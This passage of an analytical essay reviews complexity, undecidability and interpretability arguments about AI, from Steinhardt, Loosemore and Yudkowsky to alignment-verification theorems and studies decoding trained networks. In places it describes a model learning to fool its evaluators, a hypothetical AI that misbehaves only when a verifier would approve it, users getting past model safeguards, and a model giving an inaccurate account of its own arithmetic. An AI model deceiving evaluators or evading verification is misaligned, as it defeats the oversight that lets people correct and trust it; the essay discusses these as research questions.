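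Steinhardt also considers the objection that neurons, unlike people or firms, are not adaptive agents. He answers that groups of neurons might become something like agents, and compares them to compulsions in obsessive-compulsive disorder, which can produce reasons for their own continuation. The comparison suggests something to look for inside networks, but it is not evidence that it occurs there. He wrote that resistance to change and emergent goals were not yet common in deep networks, though he expected them to become so.

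### Agents and people together

His argument is more convincing about the larger system that forms when AI models interact with people, firms and one another, because the parts of that system do change how they respond. Users look for prompts that get round a model's safeguards, developers retrain the model, and the users try again. Even if every model in the system has frozen weights, people keep changing their behaviour and developers keep replacing the models.

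Steinhardt's main claim is that such systems resist control. His examples include the Covid-19 pandemic, during parts of which people became less cautious as cases fell and more cautious as they rose. This kept pushing R, the average number of people each infected person infects, back towards 1, the level at which cases hold steady. Society seemed to have a "goal" of keeping R there, although nobody wanted that, and many policies had surprisingly little effect.

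He thinks the usual engineering methods don't solve this problem. Engineers divide a system into modules, but the modules of a complex adaptive system adjust to one another until the divisions blur. They also add spare parts for safety, but in an adaptive system spare parts can undo an intervention, just as traffic moves to the next street when one is closed.

In the pandemic example, someone who knew about the feedback could have predicted that R would stay near 1 without knowing what any particular person would do. So a system can resist control and still be predictable in the respect that matters. The example shows only that predictions of a policy's effect fail when they assume everyone else will carry on as before.

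One reader objected that the argument is partly circular, since people tend to call a system complex because it is hard to understand and control. The reader added that most of the examples describe a single attempt at control, whereas people can learn from repeated attempts. The second point is fair for interest rates, which central banks adjust many times, but it is less reassuring for an AI whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

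Steinhardt recommends starting training with good evaluators. If the evaluators make many mistakes at first and improve gradually, the model might learn to fool them, then become better at deception as they become better at detecting it, much as low doses of an antibiotic let resistant bacteria survive. If the evaluators are good from the start, successful deception would require a large jump from anything the model already does. Another reader replied that no evaluator will be good enough once a model is far more capable than its overseers. The advice is still useful for weaker models, but developers often don't have good enough evaluators at the start to follow it.

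In their review *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (2025), Kolt and colleagues apply the same thinking to policy. They point to links between AI and critical infrastructure, which could let one failure set off others, and to the feedback that arises when developers train models on text that earlier models wrote. In Steinhardt's simple example of such feedback, writing assistants make one style of prose easier to produce, so that style may spread, enter the training data and become easier still. Suppose the style starts at 10% of all text, or odds of 1 to 9, and each round of writing and training doubles the odds. After four rounds the odds are 16 to 9, or 64% of all text.

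Kolt and colleagues draw on public health and climate policy to argue that AI governance should have three features: early and scalable intervention, adaptive institutions, and risk thresholds that trigger a timely response. These features make sense for a process that doubles, because a regulator who waits for clear harm will have few doublings left in which to act. But regulators have to base a threshold on something they can measure, and the feedback that makes early action valuable also makes it hard to know in advance which quantity to watch.

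### Studying models by what they do

Researchers can study a model as a complex system without settling whether its parts adapt. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, call language models complex systems because their behaviours are discovered more often than engineered. They argue that researchers need a much better account of what models do before they can explain how the mechanisms produce that behaviour.

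They imagine that a company releases a model called the "Newformer", which works quite differently from the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and beats it on most standard tests. The training data are public, but nobody can afford to train the model again, and smaller versions don't behave like the original. Methods that depend on the details of Transformers would be useless. Questions about behaviour would still make sense, such as whether the model repeats phrases more often than its training data do, or how many examples it needs to pick up a task.

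When Transformers replaced recurrent networks, the methods researchers had developed to study the older design's internal gates did not carry over. Researchers moved on without ever having a theory of how the older language models worked.

Holtzman and colleagues define a behaviour as a rule that takes a model's input and predicts some feature of its output, such as whether the text will get stuck in a loop. Their standard for a good rule is close to minimum message length. They look for the rule with the smallest value of

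length of the rule + α × H(output, given the rule's prediction)

H is uncertainty in bits, as in Hoel's measure, and α sets how much predicting the output matters compared with keeping the rule short. Suppose a model answers yes and no equally often and always agrees with the user's stated opinion. A rule describing this pattern removes 1 bit of uncertainty per answer. If the rule takes 100 bits to write down, it is worth having when α is more than 100. The formula also shows why a perfect prediction can be worthless as an explanation. If a model involves no randomness, the rule that best predicts its output is a copy of the model itself.

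Their best evidence that researchers should study behaviour first is the history of one discovery. Researchers noticed that Transformers could correctly copy unfamiliar names from earlier in a text. This led others to look for the parts responsible, and then to find related parts that seem to help models learn from examples in their context. Work that started from mechanisms has sometimes led to mistaken conclusions. Several teams found that the vectors models use to represent words point in unevenly spread directions, took this for a defect and tried to correct it. Later studies suggested that the unevenness may do no harm and may even help.

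These cases show that behaviour is a good guide to which mechanisms deserve study, but not that a list of behaviours is enough, since each rule is known to hold only for the range of inputs on which someone has checked it.

### Loosemore's predictions

Loosemore expected hand-designed systems to stall. The economist Robin Hanson described such a case in a 2011 debate, included in a collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky. Lenat's program Eurisko improved at first, but its growth then slowed and stopped. Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge, and went on to build Cyc, an enormous hand-written store of common-sense knowledge. Yudkowsky pointed out that Cyc had not taken off either.

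Loosemore predicted this pattern, but Lenat attributed it to a shortage of knowledge rather than to complexity. Later history doesn't show which explanation is right, because the networks that eventually succeeded had far more knowledge than Eurisko and also formed their own concepts. Hanson came close to foreseeing the first advantage when he wrote in 2008 that builders would have to find a way to inherit large parts of humanity's accumulated content, which is a fair description of training on text. But in the same exchange he called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence.

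Loosemore's advice to experiment turned out to be good, but much of what he meant by intelligence did not require copying the human mind. In 2008 he also asked why AI researchers thought they could start with a design that works in narrow circumstances and adjust it until it works in general, when this would never succeed with other complex systems. Developers of language models did roughly that when they kept the basic design of a modest text predictor, made it vastly larger and trained it on more data.

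The two-weight network suggests why this worked. Training adjusts the weights based on the whole network's error, so it requires only the effect of a tiny change in each weight on that error, which calculus gives exactly. Measuring these effects by changing one weight at a time would take at least one forward pass per weight, but a single backward pass computes them all with only a few times the computation of one forward pass.

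The link between a network's local rules and its overall performance can be derived, but only for small changes to the rules and only for the training examples. Loosemore's global-local disconnect leaves out this link. His favourite example, Conway's Game of Life, does not show it because the game's rule consists of yes-or-no choices, which cannot be changed slightly.

He was right on the more basic point that successful systems would come from adaptive, tangled, nonlinear mechanisms that nobody derived from a theory of intelligence, and that their parts would not visibly reason the way the whole does. In his concept-builder story, some of the mechanisms are also permanently meaningless, and the success of training is no evidence for that.

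### Yudkowsky's warning

In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a December 2008 essay included in Hanson and Yudkowsky's collection, Yudkowsky attacked the hope of building AI without understanding it. He recalls someone praising neural networks for solving problems without anyone knowing how. He replied that not knowing how a network solves a problem cannot make it work better. That is plainly true, but it does not settle whether a builder needs to know.

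The essay lists five plans for doing without it:

1. Buy a computer as powerful as the brain and run the most advanced neural network algorithms on it.
2. Wait for intelligence to emerge from the internet.
3. Give a computer an enormous number of common-sense facts.
4. Scan a human brain and duplicate its parts.
5. Simulate evolution.

Yudkowsky concedes that duplicating the brain and simulating evolution would eventually work, though simulating evolution might take a computer the size of the Moon. He makes no such concession about running neural networks on a powerful computer, the plan closest to what developers did. In the 2011 debate, he said he didn't think progress in AI was a matter of throwing computers at the problem. He had also told Hanson that a first system could hardly leave out Bayes's theorem, diagrams of cause and effect, or the step from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". He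 meant that the program should work in these ways, whether or not it contained them as written statements. Developers of language models build in none of this reasoning, so any the models have comes from training.

Some readers defend Yudkowsky by distinguishing between running a fixed algorithm on a large network and training the network's weights until it acquires new algorithms. They argue that he meant the first approach would fail, and that he was right. They add that training proceeds without any understanding of intelligence and needs huge amounts of data and computing, as one would expect if building without understanding is inefficient.

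The point about inefficiency is good, but the rest of the defence is hard to accept. The advanced neural network algorithms of 2008 were mostly methods of training, and in other writing from the period Yudkowsky discussed networks trained this way and mocked people's hopes for them. A better defence is that he was attacking bad reasons. Many enthusiasts expected networks to become intelligent because they looked like brains, which was a poor argument even though the networks succeeded. The networks of 2008 were also tiny by later standards, and much of the later technique did not exist. Still, anyone who followed his advice about what would work would have put their effort in the wrong place.

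His warning about safety has held up better. He told the enthusiast that even if such a plan produced an AI, "you wouldn't be able to predict any kind of positive outcome from it". In another 2008 essay, he called neural networks opaque and described a nightmare in which the field has powerful, mature techniques that are no use for building a friendly AI. Developers did go on to build capable systems before looking for ways to understand them. A good outcome is still possible, but confidence in one needs a basis other than the design.

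Hanson commented under the essay that some systems may simply be "a mass of details" that one has to master as details. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights into intelligence exist is a separate question from whether anyone will find them soon. The success of training shows that builders could make a great deal of progress without such insights, but it doesn't answer either question.

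### An argument that machine intelligence is impossible

Landgrebe and Smith draw a much stronger conclusion from complexity than Loosemore did. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, so they don't deny that its mechanisms determine what it does. Their argument, slightly shortened, runs as follows:

1. Artificial general intelligence requires a machine at least comparable to a human in intelligence.
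2. The only way to build one is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. Artificial general intelligence is therefore impossible.

They mean this as a claim about all future software, and say that nobody will ever engineer general cognition even at the level of a crow. They distinguish what is impossible with today's technology, what physics forbids and what mathematics rules out, and they put machine intelligence mainly in the last group. They compare it to the halting problem, the task of writing a program that decides, for every program and input, whether it will ever stop, which mathematicians have proved impossible.

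The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), he distinguishes the claim that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems from the claim that no method could ever exist. Their argument needs the second claim, but their evidence supports only the first. They cite the physicists Feynman and Heisenberg as having ruled out the necessary advance in mathematics, but the opinions of eminent people are not a proof. Rapaport also notes that they come close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model predictively, although according to the textbook they rely on, such systems are algorithmic and can be understood.

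He then questions whether a complete model is necessary. A machine can produce the same results as a person without copying the process, and AI researchers mostly want the results. Every model leaves things out, including the ones in people's heads, but people can still drive cars and hold conversations. A self-driving car doesn't have to be perfect to be safer than a human driver. Rapaport compares the argument to saying that nobody can reach the Moon because no ladder is long enough, even though a rocket can get there.

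The record since then supports him on this point. In a passage he quotes from their August 2022 book, Landgrebe and Smith say it is impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network that could respond appropriately in any given conversation. ChatGPT appeared that November. As of late 2026, more than a billion people use AI, and models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. None of this required a predictive model of the brain. The premise that emulation is the only way is therefore false, so the conclusion doesn't follow even if nobody ever models a brain. Landgrebe and Smith could still say that their standard includes coping with the physical and social world as an animal does, where success is harder to judge. But that would be a claim about how far the systems have got rather than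 about mathematical impossibility.

Some of Rapaport's own expectations have held up less well. He thought that statistical learning would not be enough by itself, and that programs like ChatGPT only uncovered what was already in their data, but it is hard to describe their new proofs that way. He recommended combining neural networks with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules of logic. Some current systems do something like this when they write code or use proof-checking software, though the networks still do much more of the work than he expected.

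## Does determined behaviour have to be predictable?

Determined behaviour doesn't have to be predictable, as the Game of Life shows. The rule and the starting pattern determine everything that happens on the board, but no method can tell, for every pattern, whether it will die out. We can still prove some facts about the same board without running it. Arguments about AI often wrongly conclude that a particular program is unpredictable because no method can predict every program.

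### Processes without shortcuts

The physicist Stephen Wolfram coined the term "computational irreducibility" for processes whose outcome nobody can work out faster than by carrying out every step. The orbit of a planet is reducible, because an astronomer can predict where Mars will be in a century without calculating its position for every day in between. Wolfram thinks many cellular automata with simple rules are irreducible.

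Irreducibility applies to a range of questions rather than a single one, because any single question has a shortcut once somebody knows the answer. For example, nobody needs to run the R pentomino again to find out that it settles at step 1,103, and its behaviour after that is easy to predict. It is therefore irreducible for at most 1,103 steps, and nobody has proved that it is irreducible even for those. Many other patterns do have shortcuts. A program called Hashlife stores what each block of cells turned into and reuses the result whenever the same block appears again.

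More generally, mathematicians have proved that for some families of computations, no program can get every answer with far less work than the computations themselves take. People have built working computers inside the Game of Life, so the game contains such families too. But this result does not identify any particular pattern that lacks a shortcut.

Chaos makes determined behaviour unpredictable for a different reason, which is that small errors in measuring the starting state grow exponentially. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives the time for which a forecast remains good as

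T = (1/λ) log(δ / Cε)

Here ε is the initial error, δ is the largest error the forecaster will accept, λ is the rate at which errors grow and C is a constant. If errors double every day, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days. This limits forecasts of the weather and of much else in an AI's environment. It matters less for forecasting the AI program itself, because a computer's state, like a Life board, can be copied exactly. Ganguly also argues that an agent cannot in general compute how far ahead its own predictions will hold, but only sketches a proof.

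### Halting and dying out

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will stop. Suppose a program H could do this. Someone could then write a second program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program would stop if given its own text. D runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, whatever H outputs about D is wrong, so H cannot exist.

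A question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. Whether a Life pattern dies out is undecidable because people can build computers on the board. *Conway's Game of Life is Omniperiodic* (Brown, Karpovich and colleagues, 2023) describes an early argument that uses a computer able to destroy itself without leaving debris. For any program, someone could therefore build a pattern that runs it and, if it stops, removes every live cell. The pattern dies out if and only if the program stops, so a method for telling which patterns die out would solve the halting problem.

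If a pattern dies out, running it for long enough will show this. But there is no general way to tell whether a pattern that is still alive after a million steps will ever die out.

### Rice's theorem and its limits

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to every property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem implies that, for any such property, no program can decide for every program whether it has the property.

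Safety is an example. Suppose a program that never outputs anything counts as safe. Given any program P, we can write a program Q that first runs P without showing its output and then, if P stops, outputs something harmful. Q is unsafe if and only if P stops, so a perfect safety checker could be used to solve the halting problem.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the theorem covers only behaviour, so a program can easily decide whether a machine's description has at most 100 states. Questions with a time limit are also decidable. We can find out whether a program does anything harmful in its first thousand steps on a given input by running it for a thousand steps.

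Neither theorem shows that any particular program is unpredictable. A program that ignores its input, prints "hello" and stops is plainly safe. In the technical sense, a single yes-or-no question is never undecidable, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers it correctly, though it may be hard to know which.

Two related limits do apply to individual programs. A single program's behaviour can be undecidable across the full range of its inputs, as with an interpreter, which runs whatever program it receives. It may also be impossible to prove from a given set of axioms that a particular program runs forever. For example, a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics will never stop if those axioms are consistent, but Gödel's work implies that there is then no proof of this from the axioms themselves.

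The theorems also allow a checker that is never wrong but sometimes gives no answer. It passes only the programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones. Turing and Rice ruled out a perfect checker for arbitrary programs, but a designer can choose which program to write and can rewrite a rejected one until it passes.

### Provable facts about the Game of Life

A lone glider will be 100 cells further along its diagonal after 400 steps. We can prove this by checking only the first four steps, because the rule is the same everywhere on the board and at every step.

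Each cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its eight neighbours, so no influence can travel faster than one cell per step. If every live cell is more than 500 cells away from some spot, that spot will still be empty after 500 steps. This is true of every pattern, including one that works as a computer and whose eventual fate nobody can work out.

The proof by Brown and colleagues concerns oscillators, which are patterns that return to their starting state after a fixed number of steps, called the period. They showed that oscillators of every period exist. For periods of 43 or more, the proof is short. It uses a small pattern called the Snark, which turns a glider through 90 degrees and is ready for another one 43 steps later. Four Snarks can send a glider round a rectangular loop with sides n and m cells long, measured diagonally. The glider takes four steps per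 cell, and each Snark delays it by two steps, so one lap takes

4(2n + 2m) + 4 × 2 = 8(n + m + 1) steps

If there are eight equally spaced gliders in the loop, the pattern repeats whenever each glider reaches the position of the one ahead of it. This happens every n + m + 1 steps. To get a period of 100, for example, we can set n = 49 and m = 50.

Oscillators with shorter periods took much longer to find, because people had to discover most of them one at a time. Conway knew of patterns with periods 1 and 2 in 1969, and the last two missing periods, 19 and 41, were filled in 2023.

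Long before that, enthusiasts knew that only a finite number of periods could be missing. They reasoned that a glider could hit a cluster of stationary patterns and set off a chain of collisions that builds a computer. The computer would send out a new glider at a right angle to the first, rebuild the cluster and destroy itself, so the arrangement would work like an enormous Snark. This proof about Life's periodic patterns therefore relied on the ability to build computers in Life, which also makes it undecidable whether a pattern will die out.

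### The function that "does not exist"

Taken literally, Loosemore's claim that no function can generate all of Life's regular forms from its rule is false. A short program can go through finite patterns in order of size, run each one for longer and longer, and print any that returns to its starting shape, whether in the same place or elsewhere. The list will eventually include every oscillator and every moving pattern like the glider. A slightly longer test would detect glider guns. But the program finds these forms by running the game rather than deriving them from the rule. It would also be useless in practice, since a 20 by 20 square alone can hold 2⁴⁰⁰ patterns.

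A narrower version of the claim is true, because no algorithm can determine, for every pattern, whether it will die out. Loosemore's practical point also has some support. The Snark came from a computer search in 2013. In later searches, enthusiasts who had known the rule for half a century still had to try out stationary patterns around an active one. Brown and colleagues write that nobody could specify in advance which period such a search would find. Searches that start from a chosen period work well only for short periods.

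The proof for long periods nevertheless starts from the desired behaviour and works back to a pattern that produces it. A search found one reliable part, the Snark, and simple arithmetic then gave infinitely many designs. The arithmetic uses only a few facts about the Snark and ignores what its cells do at each step. Loosemore could reply that he had asked about finding a rule, whereas here the rule is known and only the pattern is missing. But developers of neural networks are in much the same position as people looking for oscillators, because they usually keep the neurons' arithmetic fixed and search for weights.

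### What a finite board changes

Some questions about Life are undecidable only because the board is unlimited. A closed 10 by 10 grid has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, so any pattern on it must repeat an earlier state within that many steps and then cycle forever. We can therefore answer any question about a pattern's future by running it until it repeats. Since there are finitely many patterns, questions about all of them are decidable too.

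Many of these questions still take too long to answer by going through every state. At a billion states per second, checking them all would take about 40 trillion years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

The number of states determines how long enumeration would take, but other methods are sometimes much faster. A constraint solver can fill in a pattern cell by cell and abandon it as soon as it breaks a requirement, which rules out every pattern that begins the same way. According to Brown and colleagues, solvers have helped to settle how densely live cells can fill a pattern that never changes. They still work only for oscillators with fairly short periods.

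Questions can become undecidable again when we ask them about finite boards of every size. For example, no method can determine, for every pattern, whether there is a closed board on which it dies out before reaching the edge, although we can check any one size. Such a board exists if and only if the pattern dies out on the infinite board. Gumbau Mezquita uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 to make a similar point about computers, that certifying a property across all possible finite systems is undecidable even though certifying one finite system is decidable.

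### The exchange of 2008

In March 2008, a blogger replied to Loosemore's workshop paper by distinguishing two kinds of irreducibility. One, which the mathematician Gregory Chaitin had studied, concerns mathematical truths that have no proof. The other is Wolfram's kind, where running the system gives the answer. The blogger thought Wolfram's kind matters more for AI and comes from search itself. A planning program must search through a great many possible plans, and its designers would not need it if they could predict the result from the basic rules. A logically designed AI would therefore be irreducible too, so irreducibility is no argument against logical design.

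This is a good reply to the claim that unpredictable behaviour requires complicated parts. We can still guarantee some things about such behaviour. For example, a programmer can prove that a route finder always returns the shortest route on any map, without knowing which route it will return.

The blogger did concede to Loosemore that designers may have to find good approximations by experiment. A program cannot search through everything on a hard problem, so it has to approximate, and good approximations usually don't follow from the description of the problem. One commenter was less concerned, writing that computer scientists had known since Turing that they could not analyse every program, and that this had never stopped people from writing programs that work.

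Loosemore answered in the comments that his argument was about mechanisms, not behaviour such as planning. He said a census of the systems that people call complex would show that most have parts that depend on one another in tangled, nonlinear ways. He admitted that this common feature is very hard to define and that no fixed set of features always leads to complexity. But he thought that every proposed design for an AI moves towards such mechanisms, especially once its designers explain how it will develop.

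This reply protects Loosemore from the blogger's objection, but it also means that the theorems no longer support him. Turing's and Rice's results are certain but concern programs in general. A tendency among tangled systems would be more relevant to real AI designs, but the evidence for it has to come from actual systems. As in 2005, Loosemore cited no particular study. His claim is also very hard to test, because he expected that if he was right, researchers would never see clear evidence of it, since they could always blame their difficulties on not having done enough work.

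### From one forward pass to an endless loop

A single forward pass through a neural network with a billion weights takes a few billion additions and multiplications, which a modern chip can do in a fraction of a second. Anyone who wants to know what the network computes for a particular input can find out by running it.

Questions about every input are much harder. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, studied very narrow networks, with at most four neurons in any layer, that replace negative results with zero. They asked whether any starting point in a given region leads the network to an output in another region, which could represent a dangerous action. They also considered feeding the output back in as the next input. The difficulty in the worst case depends on how many passes the network may make:

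- *One pass.* The problem is NP-complete. Someone who has found a bad input can quickly show that it is bad, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.
- *Up to T passes.* If T is small enough that running all the passes is practical, the problem is still NP-complete. If T may be an enormous number written in a few digits, it is NEXP-complete, so in general there isn't even a quick way to confirm a correct answer.
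- *No limit.* The problem is undecidable.

The last result holds because such a network can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a fixed program and an unlimited tape of 0s and 1s. The network stores the part of the tape to the left of the machine's current position as a single number between 0 and 1, writing each 0 on the tape as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3, in base 4. For example, 011 becomes 0.133 in base 4, or 31/64. This part of the tape starts with a 0 if the number is below ½ and with a 1 if it is above ¾. The gap between ½ and ¾ matters because the network's output can't jump as its input changes. A second number stores the rest of the tape and the machine's internal state, a third holds intermediate results and a fourth flags invalid inputs.

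This requires numbers with unlimited precision. On a real chip, four 32-bit numbers have at most 2¹²⁸ combined states, so the question is decidable, like questions about the 10 by 10 board. The results also describe the hardest cases, so a particular network may be much easier to check.

Language models raise similar problems. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) considers simplified transformers in which each attention step picks exactly one position in the text. Deciding whether two of these transformers always give the same output can require memory that grows exponentially with their size.

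### Undecidability and alignment

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies Rice's theorem to the question of whether an AI does what its designers intend. The paper assumes that there is already a program, the "judge", that takes an AI's input and output and returns whether the output is acceptable. A verifier would have to decide whether a given AI satisfies the judge on every input. No verifier can do this for every AI, because an AI could run a copy of the verifier on its own code and misbehave if and only if the verifier approved it.

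Melo and colleagues conclude that designers should build safety in from the start instead of trying to verify arbitrary systems. By combining parts they have proved safe, only in ways that preserve safety, designers can build infinitely many safe systems. Wilson made much the same proposal in 2005. Melo and colleagues add that every system should be certain to halt. A network with a fixed number of layers always halts, so if its input is L bits long, someone could in principle check all 2ᴸ inputs. They accept that this is impractical. An input of 100 bits, about twelve characters of text, already allows as many possibilities as the 10 by 10 board.

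Their less demanding method is to run the judge on every output and replace any output it rejects with a harmless default. This gives a real guarantee for any program that halts, if the judge is right, but most of the difficulty is then in writing the judge. That is easy if the AI has to output a number between 0 and 1, and much harder if it gives advice whose effects may appear years later.

The guarantee can also fail when a model runs in a loop, as an AI agent does. Each forward pass halts, but the loop might not. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that stops the system after a fixed number of steps, or a reward that falls with time:

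U = R(s) − C(t)

R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a penalty that keeps rising until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter is safer because it works whatever the system's goal is. The falling reward works only if the system pursues it, so a verifier would also need to establish that it does.

Even when we can decide whether a system halts, its other properties can be undecidable, contrary to what Melo and colleagues write. Suppose a program takes a number n, runs a given Game of Life pattern for n steps and reports whether any cells are still alive. It halts for every n. But to decide whether it will ever report an empty board, we would have to know whether the pattern dies out, and no method can decide that for every pattern. Exhaustive checking also requires a limit on the inputs, which their example network has.

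Gumbau Mezquita replies that requiring AIs to be finite and to halt does not solve the problem. Even one fixed system may take impossibly long to check in the worst case, and an AI that modifies itself could turn into any of infinitely many systems. The article proves that, for some kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next change will preserve a safety property. It concludes that nobody can certify that a system will remain safe unless it has stopped changing what it does.

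The conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. Suppose that each modification adds 1 to all of a program's outputs, and that a program is safe if it always gives an output and never outputs 13. A program that always outputs 12 becomes unsafe at the next change, and the theorem applies, so no algorithm can predict the effect of the next change on every program. But a program that always outputs 20 will output 21 after the next change, then 22 after the one after that, and so on. We can prove that it will always be safe even though it never stops changing. If someone could design a system that met Wilson's requirement that no permitted change may take an AI's goals outside an acceptable range, the same kind of proof would apply to it.

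*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* makes a similar leap from Gödel's and Turing's theorems to the claim that any AI expressive enough for general intelligence will behave in undecidable and irreducible ways. But a system that can run any program need not be unpredictable in everything it does. Conway's Game of Life can run any program, for example, yet the path of a lone glider on its board is easy to predict.

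*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives a more careful account and reviews many recent results of this kind. One of them, from 2021, proves that no general method can decide whether a sufficiently expressive system's next action will cause harm. Großmann describes such results as worst-case limits, which do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. Despite its title, the article allows that narrow alignment problems may be solvable, and denies only that anyone can guarantee alignment in open-ended conditions. The theorems count against a general procedure for certifying any AI in any situation, but they leave open whether someone could design a particular AI with a proof of safety.

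That possibility helps developers of today's models less, because it depends on choosing a program that is easy to prove things about. Training selects weights for how well they perform and does not favour weights that make a proof easy. The theorems don't rule out a proof about the resulting network, but there is no general reason to expect a short one.

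## Do the mechanisms inside trained networks explain their behaviour?

Researchers have worked out how a few small trained networks produce their behaviour. In large language models, they have explained many individual parts and some individual answers, but not most of the behaviour. It can be possible to explain a network even if nobody can prove anything about it, and experiments can show how much of its behaviour can be explained.

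### A microprocessor and a small network

Complete access to a mechanism does not guarantee an explanation. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip from the 1970s. They used a simulation that tracks all 3,510 of its transistors and treated three video games as the chip's behaviours. In one experiment, modelled on studies of brain damage, they disabled each transistor in turn and checked which games still ran. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, because each helps with a basic operation that the game happens to need. A researcher who saw only these results could wrongly conclude that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong.

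Their other methods, such as looking for correlations between transistors, also found patterns but did not reveal how the chip processes information. Any engineer who knows the design can explain the chip in terms of logic gates, registers and instructions, so the failure counts against the methods and not against the existence of an explanation. It also shows that researchers can find out what breaks when a part is missing without learning what the part does.

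Six years later, Neel Nanda and colleagues recovered the method used by a network that nobody had designed in detail. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), they trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained the network on only 30% of the possible pairs, but it eventually learned to answer the others too.

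The team found that the network represents each number a by the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113, for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It combines the angles for the two numbers according to a rule from school trigonometry,

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and its score for each possible answer c is roughly a weighted sum, over the five values of k, of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

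If c is correct, every term is 1. A single value of k would not reliably pick out the right answer. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high still gets 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. With k = 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.99. Different values of k give high scores to different wrong answers, so adding the terms together separates those answers from the correct one.

The team tested this account by removing the five frequencies from the network's calculations, which ruined its answers, while removing the others did no harm. The account also explained why the network abruptly began to get new pairs right, long after it had memorised its examples. The trigonometric method had been growing steadily in the weights before the change.

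One step remained unexplained, because the rule requires multiplication and the neurons don't multiply. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues (2024) later found that the neurons approximate the result, much like estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin strips. Other researchers trained similar networks on the same task and found that some use a different method. An explanation of one network may therefore not apply to another, even when they behave alike.

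### Tracing answers in a production model

Nobody has decoded a large language model as thoroughly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then in public use. They believed that most neurons mix unrelated concepts, so they trained a substitute for the layers of neurons. It has 30 million units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each prompt, they drew a graph of which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the answer.

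When a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. The team then replaced the Texas features with ones for California, and the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step and does not rely only on a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

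The model used a less familiar method to add 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum while another works out from the 6 and 9 that the last digit is 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it did this, the model describes carrying the 1, as people learn to do at school. Only inspecting the network's internal mechanisms revealed that this description was wrong.

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That is not the same as explaining a quarter of the model's behaviour, because they chose the prompts, most of which were short, and even a successful graph covers only part of the calculation. The method also takes the model's attention as given, so it does not explain how the model selects which earlier pieces of text to draw information from. Finally, the graphs describe the substitute rather than the original model. In a smaller research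 model, a substitute working alone produced the same next piece of text as the original only about half the time, so the researchers have to add correction terms they cannot interpret. Swapping Texas for California is more convincing than the graph that suggested it, because the team made the change in the original model.

### Are single neurons understandable?

The team needed a substitute because of a theory called superposition, according to which networks pack more concepts into their neurons than they have neurons. The following example fits three concepts into two numbers:

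- A is (1, 0);
- B is (−0.5, 0.87);
- C is (−0.5, −0.87).

To detect A, a neuron can multiply each number by the matching number in A, add the products and replace a negative result with zero. The result is 1 when only A is present, and 0 when only B or only C is. If A and B occur together, the numbers add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the detectors for A and B each output only about 0.5. The scheme works as long as the concepts rarely occur together, but neither number means anything by itself.

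Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026, that researchers, including himself, had misread the evidence for this. The most famous mixed neuron, in an image model from the 2010s, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it was detecting a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article on the essay. He and his colleagues had originally found almost no interpretable neurons in that model's last layer. After he later improved the network's design, without enlarging it or changing the training data, 99–100% of the layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

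For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model whose weights are public. A neuron in such a model can produce negative as well as positive values, and he counts these two "poles" separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

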